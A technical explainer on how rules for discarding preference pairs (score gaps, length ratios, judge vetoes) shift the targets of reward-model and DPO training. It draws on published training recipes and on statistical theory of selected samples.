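# How filtering rules for preference pairs shape what a model learns

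## Preference pairs, reward margins and the points at which pairs are discarded

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use many such pairs to adjust a language model after its initial training, so that it produces more of what people (or an automatic judge) prefer. They rarely train on every pair they could form, and use filtering rules to select which ones to keep. A rule may drop pairs whose scores are too close, pairs in which even the better response is poor, or pairs whose responses differ too much in length.

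Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides this later phase of training into three kinds of work: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference pairs belong to preference fine-tuning. Lambert considers it more complex than supervised fine-tuning because it often relies on a learned stand-in for what people want and its data are noisier. Much of the argument for filtering pairs is based on this noise.

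### From a preference to a training loss

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good the response is, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

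Here y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. A reward difference of 0 gives y_w a 50% probability of winning, a difference of 0.2 about 55%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. The difference equals the log-odds of the preference, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that y_w wins and the probability that it loses. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so only differences between rewards for the same prompt are meaningful.

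A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a reward r. To train one, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over their preference pairs. This is logistic regression with the difference between two network outputs in place of the usual weighted sum of inputs.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the derivation in compact form. It begins with a language model π that should earn a high reward without drifting far from a frozen reference model π_ref, usually a copy of the model as it stood before preference training. A coefficient β sets the price of drifting. For the model that strikes this balance best, the reward must equal β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))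 plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the rewards of two responses to one prompt and that term cancels. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(d), \qquad d = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$$

Here r̂(x, y) is the implicit reward of a response, which equals β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π_θ is the model in training. Its value is positive when training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative when less likely. Each gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a weight of β σ(−d). The weight shrinks as d grows, so a pair has little further effect once the chosen response has a much higher implicit reward.

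### Two margins for one pair

In an invented example, the prompt asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. Response A reads, "Yes. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in portions, and reheat it until steaming." Response B reads, "Yes, you can freeze it." An outside judge model scores A at 8 and B at 5 on a ten-point scale, so A becomes the chosen response. The external margin, which is the difference between the judge's scores, is 3.

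The implicit margin comes from the model being trained. Suppose the reference model gives A a log-probability of −30 and B one of −9 (a longer text usually has a lower total probability). Partway through training, the model gives A −27 and B −10. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward of A is 0.1 × (−27 + 30) = 0.3 and that of B is 0.1 × (−10 + 9) = −0.1. The implicit margin is 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% probability that A wins. With β = 0.5, the same log-probabilities give an implicit margin of 2.0 and a probability of 88%, so this pair would already have lost most of its influence on training. Both values are in current use, with β = 0.1 in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) and β = 0.5 in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

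The implicit and external margins are easy to confuse, but they have different units. The implicit margin is measured in log-odds, while the external margin is a gap between a judge's scores, such as 3 points out of 10, and is not in log-odds unless somebody has calibrated the scale. More importantly, the DPO loss does not include the external margin. At the first training step the model still equals its reference, so every implicit margin is zero and a pair scored 8 against 5 has the same weight as one scored 10 against 1. Once the judge has picked the winner, the size of the external margin can affect standard DPO only through the filtering rule.

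### Where a pipeline loses data

The recent and unusually explicit recipe for LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese–English models, illustrates a typical pipeline. The developers draw prompts mostly from their supervised fine-tuning data and sample four responses to each from the model they are about to train. A judge model scores each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The developers keep the pair if the best score is above 6, the gap between the two scores is at least 2, and neither response has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. For safety prompts, where the judge scores responses from 1 to 5, the best score must exceed 3 and the gap must be at least 1. Finally, they remove any pair with a sequence longer than 64,000 tokens.

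Some invented scores show what goes missing:

- Scores of 9, 8, 8 and 4 yield one pair, 9 against 4. Four responses could have formed six pairs. The two responses that scored 8 play no further part.
- Scores of 9, 9, 9 and 8 yield nothing, because the gap is 1. The prompt drops out, and it drops out because the model handles it well.
- Scores of 6, 4, 2 and 1 yield nothing either, despite a gap of 5, because the best response is not good enough. This prompt drops out because the model handles it badly.

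The label also omits the size of the preference. After filtering, a pair scored 9 and 4 is recorded the same way as a pair scored 7 and 5, with one response preferred over the other. When several responses tie for the top or bottom score, the developers use a fixed random seed to select one chosen response and up to two rejected ones.

Filtering can remove more pairs of some kinds than of others. LLM-jp-4 can reason at low, medium or high effort, and the developers built preference pairs for each level. The final mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model had 154,561 pairs, with far fewer on mathematics at high effort than at low. From their Japanese mathematics data, the developers kept 2,251 pairs at low effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high, and from an English source they kept 5,000, 5,000 and 874. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* does not break down the candidates that failed at each level,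 so any explanation is a guess. High-effort answers may all be right and score alike, or they may run past the token limit.

Other pipelines discard data at stages where LLM-jp-4 does not. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) select prompts before they sample any training responses. They run four models on a large pool of questions about images and keep only the questions on which the models disagree, which they consider informative. The judge therefore never receives questions that all four models answer alike, whether rightly or wrongly.

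Filtering rules can also exclude responses because of their origin or form. The developers of the Index models considered human-written refusals for their safety pairs but chose refusals generated by the model instead. They explained that the human texts were improbable under their model, and that forcing the model towards them raised its refusal rate and made it forget other abilities. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activations. They allow repetitive outputs only as rejected responses.

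Researchers also select which labels to use. In *DharmaOCR*, a paper on models for transcribing scanned Portuguese documents, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) had two judge models score every response. They discarded all of one judge's scores after human reviewers found the other judge more faithful and consistent. Yu and colleagues score each response three times and take the median for each criterion. Other teams keep a pair only if their annotators or judges agree on the winner.

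### The rules in use

Two recipes from 2024 set the pattern of training on pairs with a clear gap between the responses. For Llama 3, Meta set a minimum gap by keeping pairs whose chosen response was labelled "significantly better" or "better" than the rejected one and discarding pairs with similar responses. For Qwen2, Alibaba's developers sampled several responses from the current model and paired the ones a reward model rated most and least preferred, which produces large gaps without a fixed threshold. Chen and colleagues, who quote both recipes, call the practice effective but apparently wasteful.

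More recent recipes often combine a minimum gap with best-against-worst pairing. Zhao and colleagues sample eight reconstructions and pair the highest-reward one that is not repetitive with the lowest-reward one overall. They keep the pair only if the rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by more than 0.2 and the chosen text matches the names and numbers of the source at least as well as the rejected one. Inputs with no valid pair are discarded. The selected pair depends heavily on the reward. The team compared two rewards on 30,000 inputs, one for general meaning and detail and one that counts only matching names and numbers. Among inputs where both rewards produced a valid pair, the two pairs were the same only 14.2% of the time.

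Another kind of rule sets an absolute standard. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, requires the chosen response to clear a quality threshold, 0.7 in its example, and the rejected response to fall below it. If both clear the threshold, the toolkit drops the pair for insufficient contrast. Cardoso and colleagues combine absolute standards with gaps. They average four scores out of 1,000 for each transcription, discard pairs in which both responses are below 800, and require a larger gap when the better response is only decent than when it is excellent. Since no score exceeds 1,000 and the smallest permitted gap is 200, a response above 800 can never be the rejected one.

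Yu and colleagues replace the overall score with a checklist written for each question. The chosen response must earn full credit on every essential item, with at most one partial credit. The rejected response must fail an essential item or earn only partial credit on two. Their weighted totals must differ by at least 5 points. From 32 samples per prompt, Yu and colleagues keep the four valid pairs with the widest gaps, using no response more than twice.

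We can apply the rules that use an overall score to the rice pair by converting its scores of 8 and 5 out of 10 to 0.8 and 0.5, or to 800 and 500. The conversion is rough, because different judges use their scales differently.

| Recipe | Condition for keeping a pair | The rice pair |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | Best score above 6; gap of at least 2; length ratio of at most 1.5 | Dropped: A is about three times as long as B |
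| *CuratorKIT* | Chosen clears 0.7; rejected falls below it | Kept |
| Cardoso and colleagues | Best score 800–899: gap of at least 400; best score 900 or more: gap of at least 200 | Dropped: the gap is 300 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gap above 0.2, plus the checks on repetition and on names and numbers | Kept |

Some rules do not use the judge. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) filters on the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the reference model. For the rice pair this is −30 − (−9) = −21. The method keeps pairs whose difference falls between a lower and an upper bound, and drops those in which either response is too improbable to pass as fluent text. The difference reflects how the reference model ranked the two responses before training, so it is not an implicit margin.

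A pairing rule can also create a gap between chosen and rejected responses without scoring them. In part of the preference data for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the chosen responses come from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The developers assume that the larger model's response is better. They also limit the length difference in chat pairs to 100 tokens, because the chosen response was often longer in the unfiltered data.

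### Why teams filter

Label noise is the most direct theoretical reason to discard pairs with small reward margins. If two rewards differ by 0.2, the Bradley–Terry model implies that about 45% of the labels will favour the worse response. A judge that returns whole numbers and varies from run to run adds further errors. Cardoso and colleagues also argue that when both responses are bad, neither gives the model a reliable target, and that when the gap is small, the updates for the chosen and the rejected response become similar and interfere with each other. However, a model can learn from a near-even split of labels that two responses are about equally good, and a rule that drops such pairs removes this information along with the noise.

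Filtering also saves compute, though mainly in training, because the team has already sampled and scored the responses by the time a filter runs. The LLM-jp-4 developers pad every sequence to 64,000 tokens, so a pair of one-line answers takes up as much room in training as a pair of long proofs, and each pass over their 154,561 pairs processes about 20 billion token positions. Cardoso and colleagues kept 49,170 of 237,260 candidate pairs, about 21%, which cuts each pass over the data to about a fifth of its original size.

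Benchmark results probably persuade most teams to discard close pairs. In translation and summarisation, Chen and colleagues got their best task scores from clear pairs alone, and adding near-ties to standard DPO made the scores worse. The Olmo 3 developers first tried to improve an older preference dataset by generating its responses with better models, which gained them nothing, but pairs built to have a large quality gap did clearly better. This is consistent with *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which found in experiments on 21 datasets that the gains from preference training were linked more to the gap between the two responses than to the quality of the chosen one, although some datasets with a positive gap did not help.

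Yu and colleagues' results show that filtering pairs with a crude score can make a model worse. Their starting model, which had received no preference training, averaged 81.14 on three visual question-answering tests. Training on pairs selected with the checklists raised the average to 82.69. Training on pairs selected by outcome alone, with the same starting model and training recipe, lowered the starting model's average by more than five points, to 75.82.

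## How discarding pairs changes the training objective

A filtering rule changes the average loss over pairs, and therefore which rewards fit best, but it doesn't change the loss on each remaining pair. Some filters change only how much each comparison counts. Others also change how often each response is preferred in the remaining data, which can bias a model even when it fits that data perfectly.

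### The loss as an average of mismatches

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) make this precise in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They start from the data, without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, the observed preference probability, p(y ≻ y′ | x), is the share of comparisons that y wins. The comparison distribution describes how often this prompt and pair of responses appear in the data, whichever response wins.

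Now take all the records of one pair together. Their average loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), where d is the model's reward difference between y and y′. This is a cross-entropy, and every cross-entropy splits into two parts. One depends only on p. The other is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the modelled probability lies from the observed one. Averaging over pairs gives the central result:

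$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + \mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim \tilde P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\;\|\;\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

Here P̃ is the comparison distribution. The divergence between probabilities p and q is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero only when p and q are equal. Training therefore adjusts the rewards so that their implied probabilities come closer to matching the observed ones, with the most weight on the pairs that occur most often.

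The constant C is the loss that remains even with a perfect match, because labels for the same pair disagree. The loss can't fall below about 0.69 for a pair whose labels split 55 to 45, or below about 0.37 for one that splits 88 to 12. Removing close pairs therefore lowers the training loss even if the rewards stay the same, so a team can't tell whether a filter helped by comparing losses before and after filtering.

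### The odds rule

Suppose that 1,000 people compare y with y′, and y wins 600 times. A filter keeps 90% of the records in which y won and 45% of those in which y′ won. That leaves 540 wins for y and 180 for y′. The odds on y were 1.5 and are now 3, because the filter kept wins for y at twice the rate. In general:

$$\text{odds after filtering} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{keep}(y\text{ wins})}{\text{keep}(y'\text{ wins})}$$

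The filter adds log[keep(y wins)/keep(y′ wins)] to the log-odds that the model is trained to match. It also multiplies the pair's weight in the comparison distribution by the pair's average keep probability, p · keep(y wins) + (1 − p) · keep(y′ wins), where p is the probability that y wins before filtering. The weights are then rescaled to sum to one. If the keep probability does not depend on which response wins, the log-odds stay the same and only the weight changes.

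A filtering rule depends on which response won if swapping a pair's labels can change whether the rule keeps it. The length-ratio limit in the LLM-jp-4 recipe does not depend on the winner, because it treats both responses alike. P2-DPO's bounds on the chosen log-probability minus the rejected one can depend on it. For the rice pair, this difference is −21 when A wins and +21 when B wins, and a range that includes one value may exclude the other. A minimum score gap does not depend on the winner if a person supplies the label and a separate judge only measures the gap. It generally does if the same noisy scores determine both the label and the gap, because the better response will win by a wide margin more often than the worse one.

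Statisticians have long used this rule to study rare diseases, where researchers may include every patient but only a fraction of healthy people. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive the rule from Bayes' rule and note that it still holds when selection bias varies with a person's characteristics. Sample-selection models, which describe data that analysts see only if it meets some condition, build on the same idea.

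### A veto that favours bullet points

Suppose people label the pairs, and a judge model then discards only half of the pairs in which people preferred a response without bullets to one with bullets. When just one response in a pair has bullets, this doubles the odds that it is the preferred one, which adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to its log-odds. The odds don't change when both responses have bullets or neither does. The reward that fits the remaining data is therefore the old reward plus 0.69 for any response with bullets.

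Because the judge discards half the pairs in which an unbulleted response beat a bulleted one, a bulleted response that people preferred 50% of the time now appears to win 67% of its comparisons, and one they preferred 40% of the time appears to win 57%. Any bulleted response that people preferred to an unbulleted one more than a third of the time now appears to win most of the time. The veto can have this effect while removing little data. If half of all pairs contain one response of each format, and each format wins half of those, the judge discards only one pair in eight.

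Checking how well the reward model fits the data would not reveal the bias, because the altered data follow the Bradley–Terry model just as well as the original data did. The reward model would also score well on a held-out test set filtered by the same veto, because that set would have the same bias. Only pairs that bypassed the judge would reveal the bias.

If the developers know the keep probabilities, they can undo the bias by weighting each surviving pair by the inverse of its keep probability. Here, each surviving win for an unbulleted response would count twice. This restores the original odds and weights on average, but makes the estimates noisier. Reweighting fails if the judge rejects every such win, because then none remain to reweight and the log-odds on bullets become infinite.

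A simpler correction is to fit the filtered data and subtract the known shift. This works when the model can represent the true log-odds but can fail badly otherwise, as an invented example from Fithian and Hastie shows. In the example, oatmeal raises the risk of a disease for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else, but the regression fits a single oatmeal effect for everyone. On the full population, the fitted effect is 1.4 in log-odds, so oatmeal looks harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the corrected effect is −0.83, so oatmeal looks protective. The results differ because the sampling also changes which people influence the fit most, and subtracting the shift doesn't undo that change.

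### When the weights matter

If some reward matches every observed probability exactly, it brings all the divergences to zero, so the weights don't change the ideal result. Otherwise, the weights determine how the errors are distributed across pairs.

Take three drafts, A, B and C, each slightly better than the next. Readers can barely tell neighbouring drafts apart but easily see the difference between the first and the last. The log-odds are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 2.0 for A over C. No set of rewards can produce these numbers, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps, which is 0.4. The best fit depends on what the filter keeps:

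| Comparisons in training | Gap A − B | Gap B − C | Gap A − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed log-odds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| All three, A–C counted four times | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| Only the close pairs, A–B and B–C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Only A–B and A–C | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Only the wide pair, A–C | undetermined | undetermined | 2.0 |

When all three pairs have equal weight, the fitted model overstates the preference gap in the close pairs (A–B and B–C) and understates it in the wide pair (A–C). If filtering keeps only the close pairs, the model matches both exactly but predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, when the true figure is 88%. If filtering keeps A–B and A–C, the model again fits its training data exactly but wrongly predicts that B is far better than C.

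If the filter keeps only the wide pair, every reward for B gives the same loss, so B's reward depends on how the network generalises from other text. Giving the close pairs a very small weight has a different effect. As long as some A-B and B-C pairs remain, in equal numbers, the ideal fit puts B halfway between A and C, with a gap of 1.0 on either side.

In that example, the order of the drafts stays the same wherever the data determine it, but this isn't guaranteed in general. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theorem about pairs in which both responses are drawn independently from one pool. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against that pool, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. The ranking therefore depends on what is in the pool,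 and adding several paraphrases of one answer can change the rewards of the others. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of these paraphrases reflects sampling and filtering as much as human preference.

A filter can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose that, among three more invented responses, D beats E 60% of the time and F 55% of the time, while E beats F 80% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, E ranks first, because its average win rate is 60% against 57.5% for D. If a filter drops the pair of E and F for being too lopsided, the remaining two comparisons can be fitted exactly, and the fit ranks D first, F second and E last, even though E beats F 80% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover the filtered data, because its proof requires every response to face the same mix of opponents.

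Disagreement among users can produce such inconsistent probabilities, even if each user's own choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives an example with responses a, b and c, where c appears in far more comparisons than the others. Most users get the most value from c, a little from a and none from b. A tiny minority values only b. Both a and b usually lose to c, but the minority's votes let b beat c slightly more often than a does. Since a and b are rarely compared with each other, the fit gives b the higher reward, although a is much better for the average user. This does harm when the trained model must stay close to a reference model that almost never produces c, because training then mainly affects the balance between a and b, and it favors b.

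This is a worst case, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how often similar cases occur. They also show that the loss in average user benefit has no upper bound when the two responses in a pair are correlated rather than drawn independently. Filters on score gaps or length ratios create such correlation, because whether they keep a response depends on the other response in the pair.

### When one reward can fit every pair

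A reward can fit the drafts only if the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, and they do not. Pukdee and colleagues state that, in general, the Bradley–Terry model can represent the data if and only if each response y to a prompt x has a positive number h(x, y) such that the odds of y over y′ equal h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for every compared pair. The reward is then log h(x, y).

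They also connect the condition to how developers build pairs. If the chosen response and the rejected response come from independent draws, given the prompt, the model can always represent the data. The reward it recovers is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

where p₊ is the distribution of chosen responses and p₋ that of rejected ones. The converse is weaker. Data that fit a Bradley–Terry model need not come from independent draws, but some independent process would give the same preference probabilities.

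The formula shows what a model can learn from pairs chosen without scores. Some Olmo 3 pairs set a large model's response against a small model's. The two responses are generated separately, so they are independent, and the reward is the log of how much more likely the larger model is than the smaller one to write a given text. This reward favours everything that distinguishes the larger model's responses, whether or not it makes them better. The developers also cap the length difference in chat pairs, which breaks the independence. But the cap does not depend on which response wins, so it does not change each response's odds of winning in the remaining pairs. Any preference for length within the cap therefore remains part of the training target.

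Other filters can turn data that fit the model into data that don't. The bullet veto doesn't do this, because it gives every bulleted response the same bonus. Suppose instead that a judge vetoes half of the shorter response's wins, but only when the lengths differ by more than 100 tokens. For three equally good responses of 100, 180 and 260 tokens, the log-odds are then 0 between neighbours and 0.69 in favour of the longest over the shortest. No reward fits all three numbers, since the zeros imply that the three responses have equal rewards. The learned reward therefore depends on how the pairs are weighted.

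Pukdee and colleagues name editing as another likely violation, because when someone writes the chosen response by revising the rejected one, each depends closely on the other. When labels come from fixed scores, y can beat y′ every time. The odds are then infinite, and no finite reward matches them. In that case, a filter can't change the target for that pair and acts only through the weights.

Pukdee and colleagues ran a synthetic test of whether training converges to the best available fit when no exact fit exists. They used 16 random vectors as both prompts and responses, computed the true rewards with a small neural network, and generated one dataset that follows the Bradley–Terry model. For a second dataset, they shifted some preference probabilities around cycles of three responses, making a more likely to be preferred to b, b to c, and c to a. No reward can represent such a cycle.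 They balanced the shifts so that the comparison distribution and the best-fitting reward stayed the same. They then trained networks on samples of increasing size, with five random seeds for each.

| Training pairs | Reward error, Bradley–Terry data | Reward error, cyclic data | Probability error, Bradley–Terry data | Probability error, cyclic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
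| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The reward error, which is the root-mean-square distance from the best-fitting reward, shrinks in both cases. The final values of 0.098 and 0.073 are close enough that five seeds could produce the difference by chance. The error in the predicted probabilities also falls, but at the largest sample it is still more than twice as high on the cyclic data, because the model can't represent cycles. The test supports the theory about what training converges to, but it doesn't measure the effect of a filter, since both datasets have the same comparison distribution. With language models, nobody knows the true reward to compare against.

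The theory so far assumes unlimited data. With finite data, the comparison distribution also affects how accurately training can estimate a reward. Pukdee and colleagues describe this effect with a quantity they call connectivity.

### What carries over to DPO

The decomposition applies directly to DPO, with the implicit reward as r. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that minimising the DPO loss selects the implicit reward closest to the true reward in the same divergence, among those the language model can express. Each pair is weighted by its number of comparisons. The odds rule also applies, because it describes the data rather than the model trained on them.

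The effect on the model's output depends on β. In the bullet example, DPO would fit an extra 0.69 of implicit reward, which means an extra 0.69/β in log-probability relative to the reference model. This multiplies the odds of a bulleted response against an unbulleted one by 4 when β = 0.5, and by 1,024 when β = 0.1, a common setting. A mild filter can therefore have a large effect, though these figures assume a fully flexible model trained to the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it.

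The target is a preference probability, which is a poor guide to how often the trained model will produce each response. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model prevents response frequencies from matching preference probabilities, even with a perfect reward model. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer to another and the reference model produces both equally often. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the ideal trained model produces the preferred answer about 4,800 times as often as the other.

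The reference model can also outweigh the preference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO fits the change from the reference model, so a model can reach its target and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. For the rice pair, the log-probability difference (A minus B) under the reference model is −21. If people prefer A 88% of the time, the reward difference is 2, and at β = 0.1 the ideal model raises the log-probability difference by 20, to −1, which leaves B about 2.7 times as likely as A. Yang and colleagues treat this as a flaw in DPO, though they accept that optimising a separate reward under the same penalty leads to the same preference. Much of B's advantage here also comes from being short, so its higher probability isn't a clear sign of bad behaviour.

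When the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, weights are harmless only if the language model can express the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which it cannot, with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter, θ, and assigns the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely.

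Comparisons between the first and third responses push θ up, because the first is better than the third. All other comparisons push it down. If the first-against-third pair dominates the data, DPO favours the first response over the best one, and the average reward falls below that of the untrained model. Working through the gradient shows that the reversal begins when this pair is about 3.6 times as common as each of the others. This happens even with correct labels and unlimited data, so a filter that ignores which response won could cause the failure just by removing the other comparisons.

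A one-parameter model is an extreme case, but even language models with billions of parameters can't set the probability of every possible text independently. Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO, a variant of DPO with adjustable terms that compensate for what the model can't express. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. DPO raised accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1%, while AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. This suggests that the limitation matters in practice, but the experiment didn't vary how often each pair appeared, so it doesn't show how much damage a filter can do.

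A separate reward model may respond differently to the same filter. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with training through a reward model, assuming unlimited data. The two methods do equally well if the reward model can express the true reward and the language model can express the ideal policy. If only the reward model can, training through it does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. In the reverse case, DPO does at least as well. A filter that changes only the weights on the comparisons could therefore damage a DPO run but leave a sufficiently flexible reward model unharmed, as long as the remaining comparisons still link all the responses.

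## What the statistics of selected samples predicts

Economists, epidemiologists and psychologists often work with data that has already been filtered, and they have worked out how several kinds of filter affect estimates. The effect depends mostly on whether the filter uses only the inputs (here, the prompt and the two responses) or also the outcome (which response won).

### Filters that depend only on the inputs

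Covariate shift occurs when a model meets a different mix of inputs in use than in training, while the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that the consequences depend on whether the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities. If it is, unweighted fitting is the best choice in large samples.

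The reason is the same as for pairs that one reward can fit exactly, and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof.

For a misspecified model the mix of training inputs does matter, as with the three drafts whose log-odds no reward could fit. Shimodaira's remedy is to multiply the loss on each input x by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

so that inputs common in use but rare in training count for more. The weights also add noise, and for samples of moderate size the best choice lies somewhere between full weights and none.

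Limits on length ratio or token count cause covariate shift, as does selecting prompts before sampling responses. So does requiring a minimum gap between a judge's scores for the two responses, if humans label the pairs and the judge's errors are unrelated to theirs. The theory suggests that these filters do little harm to a flexible reward model, but only if the remaining data still determine its parameters. A large network may be able to represent the true reward and still get it wrong for a kind of text that the filter removed entirely.

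Filtering prompts can also remove some users' preferences from the data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example in which users judge responses to their own prompts. Medical experts ask about niche topics and prefer detailed answers full of jargon. If a developer drops niche prompts, most of the experts' judgements are lost too, and the reward model has to generalize from other users' preferences to expert questions.

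### Filters that depend on which response won

Transport researchers who want to know why some commuters take the bus may interview passengers on board. This guarantees enough bus riders, but it selects people by the choice under study. To correct for this, Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, weight each person by the population share of their choice divided by its share in the sample. If 10% of commuters take the bus but half the sample does, each rider gets a weight of 0.2 and each non-rider a weight of 1.8. Researchers must know the population shares to calculate these weights.

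Logistic regression can estimate the effect of a risk factor without weights, even when the sample was selected by outcome. Suppose the log-odds of a disease are α + βz, where z is a risk factor such as years of smoking, and a study includes every sick person and a random 1% of healthy people. This multiplies everyone's odds of being sick within the sample by 100, so the intercept α rises by ln 100 ≈ 4.6 and the slope β stays the same. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, proved that researchers can analyse such a sample as if they had followed people forward in time. Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000), in *On the semi-parametric efficiency of logistic regression under case-control sampling*, showed that no other regular method estimates β more precisely in large samples, if nothing is assumed about how the risk factors are distributed.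 The sample alone can't recover α, but researchers don't need α to estimate the effect of smoking.

A Bradley–Terry model has no constant term α, because its log-odds are r(x, y) − r(x, y′), which must change sign when the two responses are swapped. The shift that a filter adds also changes sign under a swap, since keeping y's wins at twice the rate of y′'s wins is the same as keeping y′'s wins at half the rate of y's. A constant shift would have to equal its own negative, so it could only be zero. If the filter's keep rate depends on which response won, the shift must therefore vary with the responses, and the model can absorb it only by changing their rewards.

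The bullet veto had this effect, raising the reward of every bulleted response. Adding an intercept to the usual DPO loss wouldn't help. The chosen response comes first in every pair in the data, so the intercept would grow without limit.

### When the reasons for selection are hidden

Some filters depend on the outcome through factors that nobody recorded. The economist James Heckman published the standard treatment in 1979. A classic application is the effect of education on wages, which economists can observe only for people who have jobs. Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, set out the model as two equations:

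$$\text{keep the record if } w\gamma + u > 0, \qquad y = x\beta + \varepsilon$$

The selection equation contains variables w and noise u, and the outcome equation contains variables x and noise ε. Both noises are normal, with standard deviations of 1 and σ, and their correlation is ρ. Among the records that survive, the average outcome is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{kept}] = x\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(w\gamma), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

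Here φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative normal probability, so Φ(wγ) is the probability that a record is kept. The function λ, the inverse Mills ratio, is close to zero when this probability is near one and grows as it falls. An ordinary regression on the surviving records omits the λ term, so the coefficients of any inputs that correlate with λ include part of its effect. Heckman's two-step method first fits the selection equation to all records, including the discarded ones. It then calculates λ for each survivor and adds it to the outcome regression as a variable.

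In an invented example, people would rate short and long responses equally, at 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of σ = 2. A pipeline collects ratings only for responses that a judge model has passed. The judge passes long responses more often than short ones, and its verdict correlates with people's ratings (ρ = 0.5) because both depend on unrecorded merits. The pipeline sets the judge to strict or lenient at random.

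| Response | Judge setting | Share kept | λ | Average rating of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Strict | 16% | 1.53 | 6.53 |
| Short | Lenient | 50% | 0.80 | 5.80 |
| Long | Strict | 84% | 0.29 | 5.29 |
| Long | Lenient | 98% | 0.06 | 5.06 |

Under the strict setting, the surviving short responses look 1.24 points better than the long ones. This happens because the filter's judge is biased towards length, so a short response needs some other merit to pass.

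With only the strict setting, a regression couldn't separate the effect of length from that of λ, because each would have one value for short responses and another for long ones. Randomly assigning the setting makes the correction possible, because the setting affects selection but can't affect people's ratings. Among short responses, switching from lenient to strict raises both λ and the average rating by 0.73, so the coefficient on λ is 1. Subtracting λ from each of the four averages gives 5.

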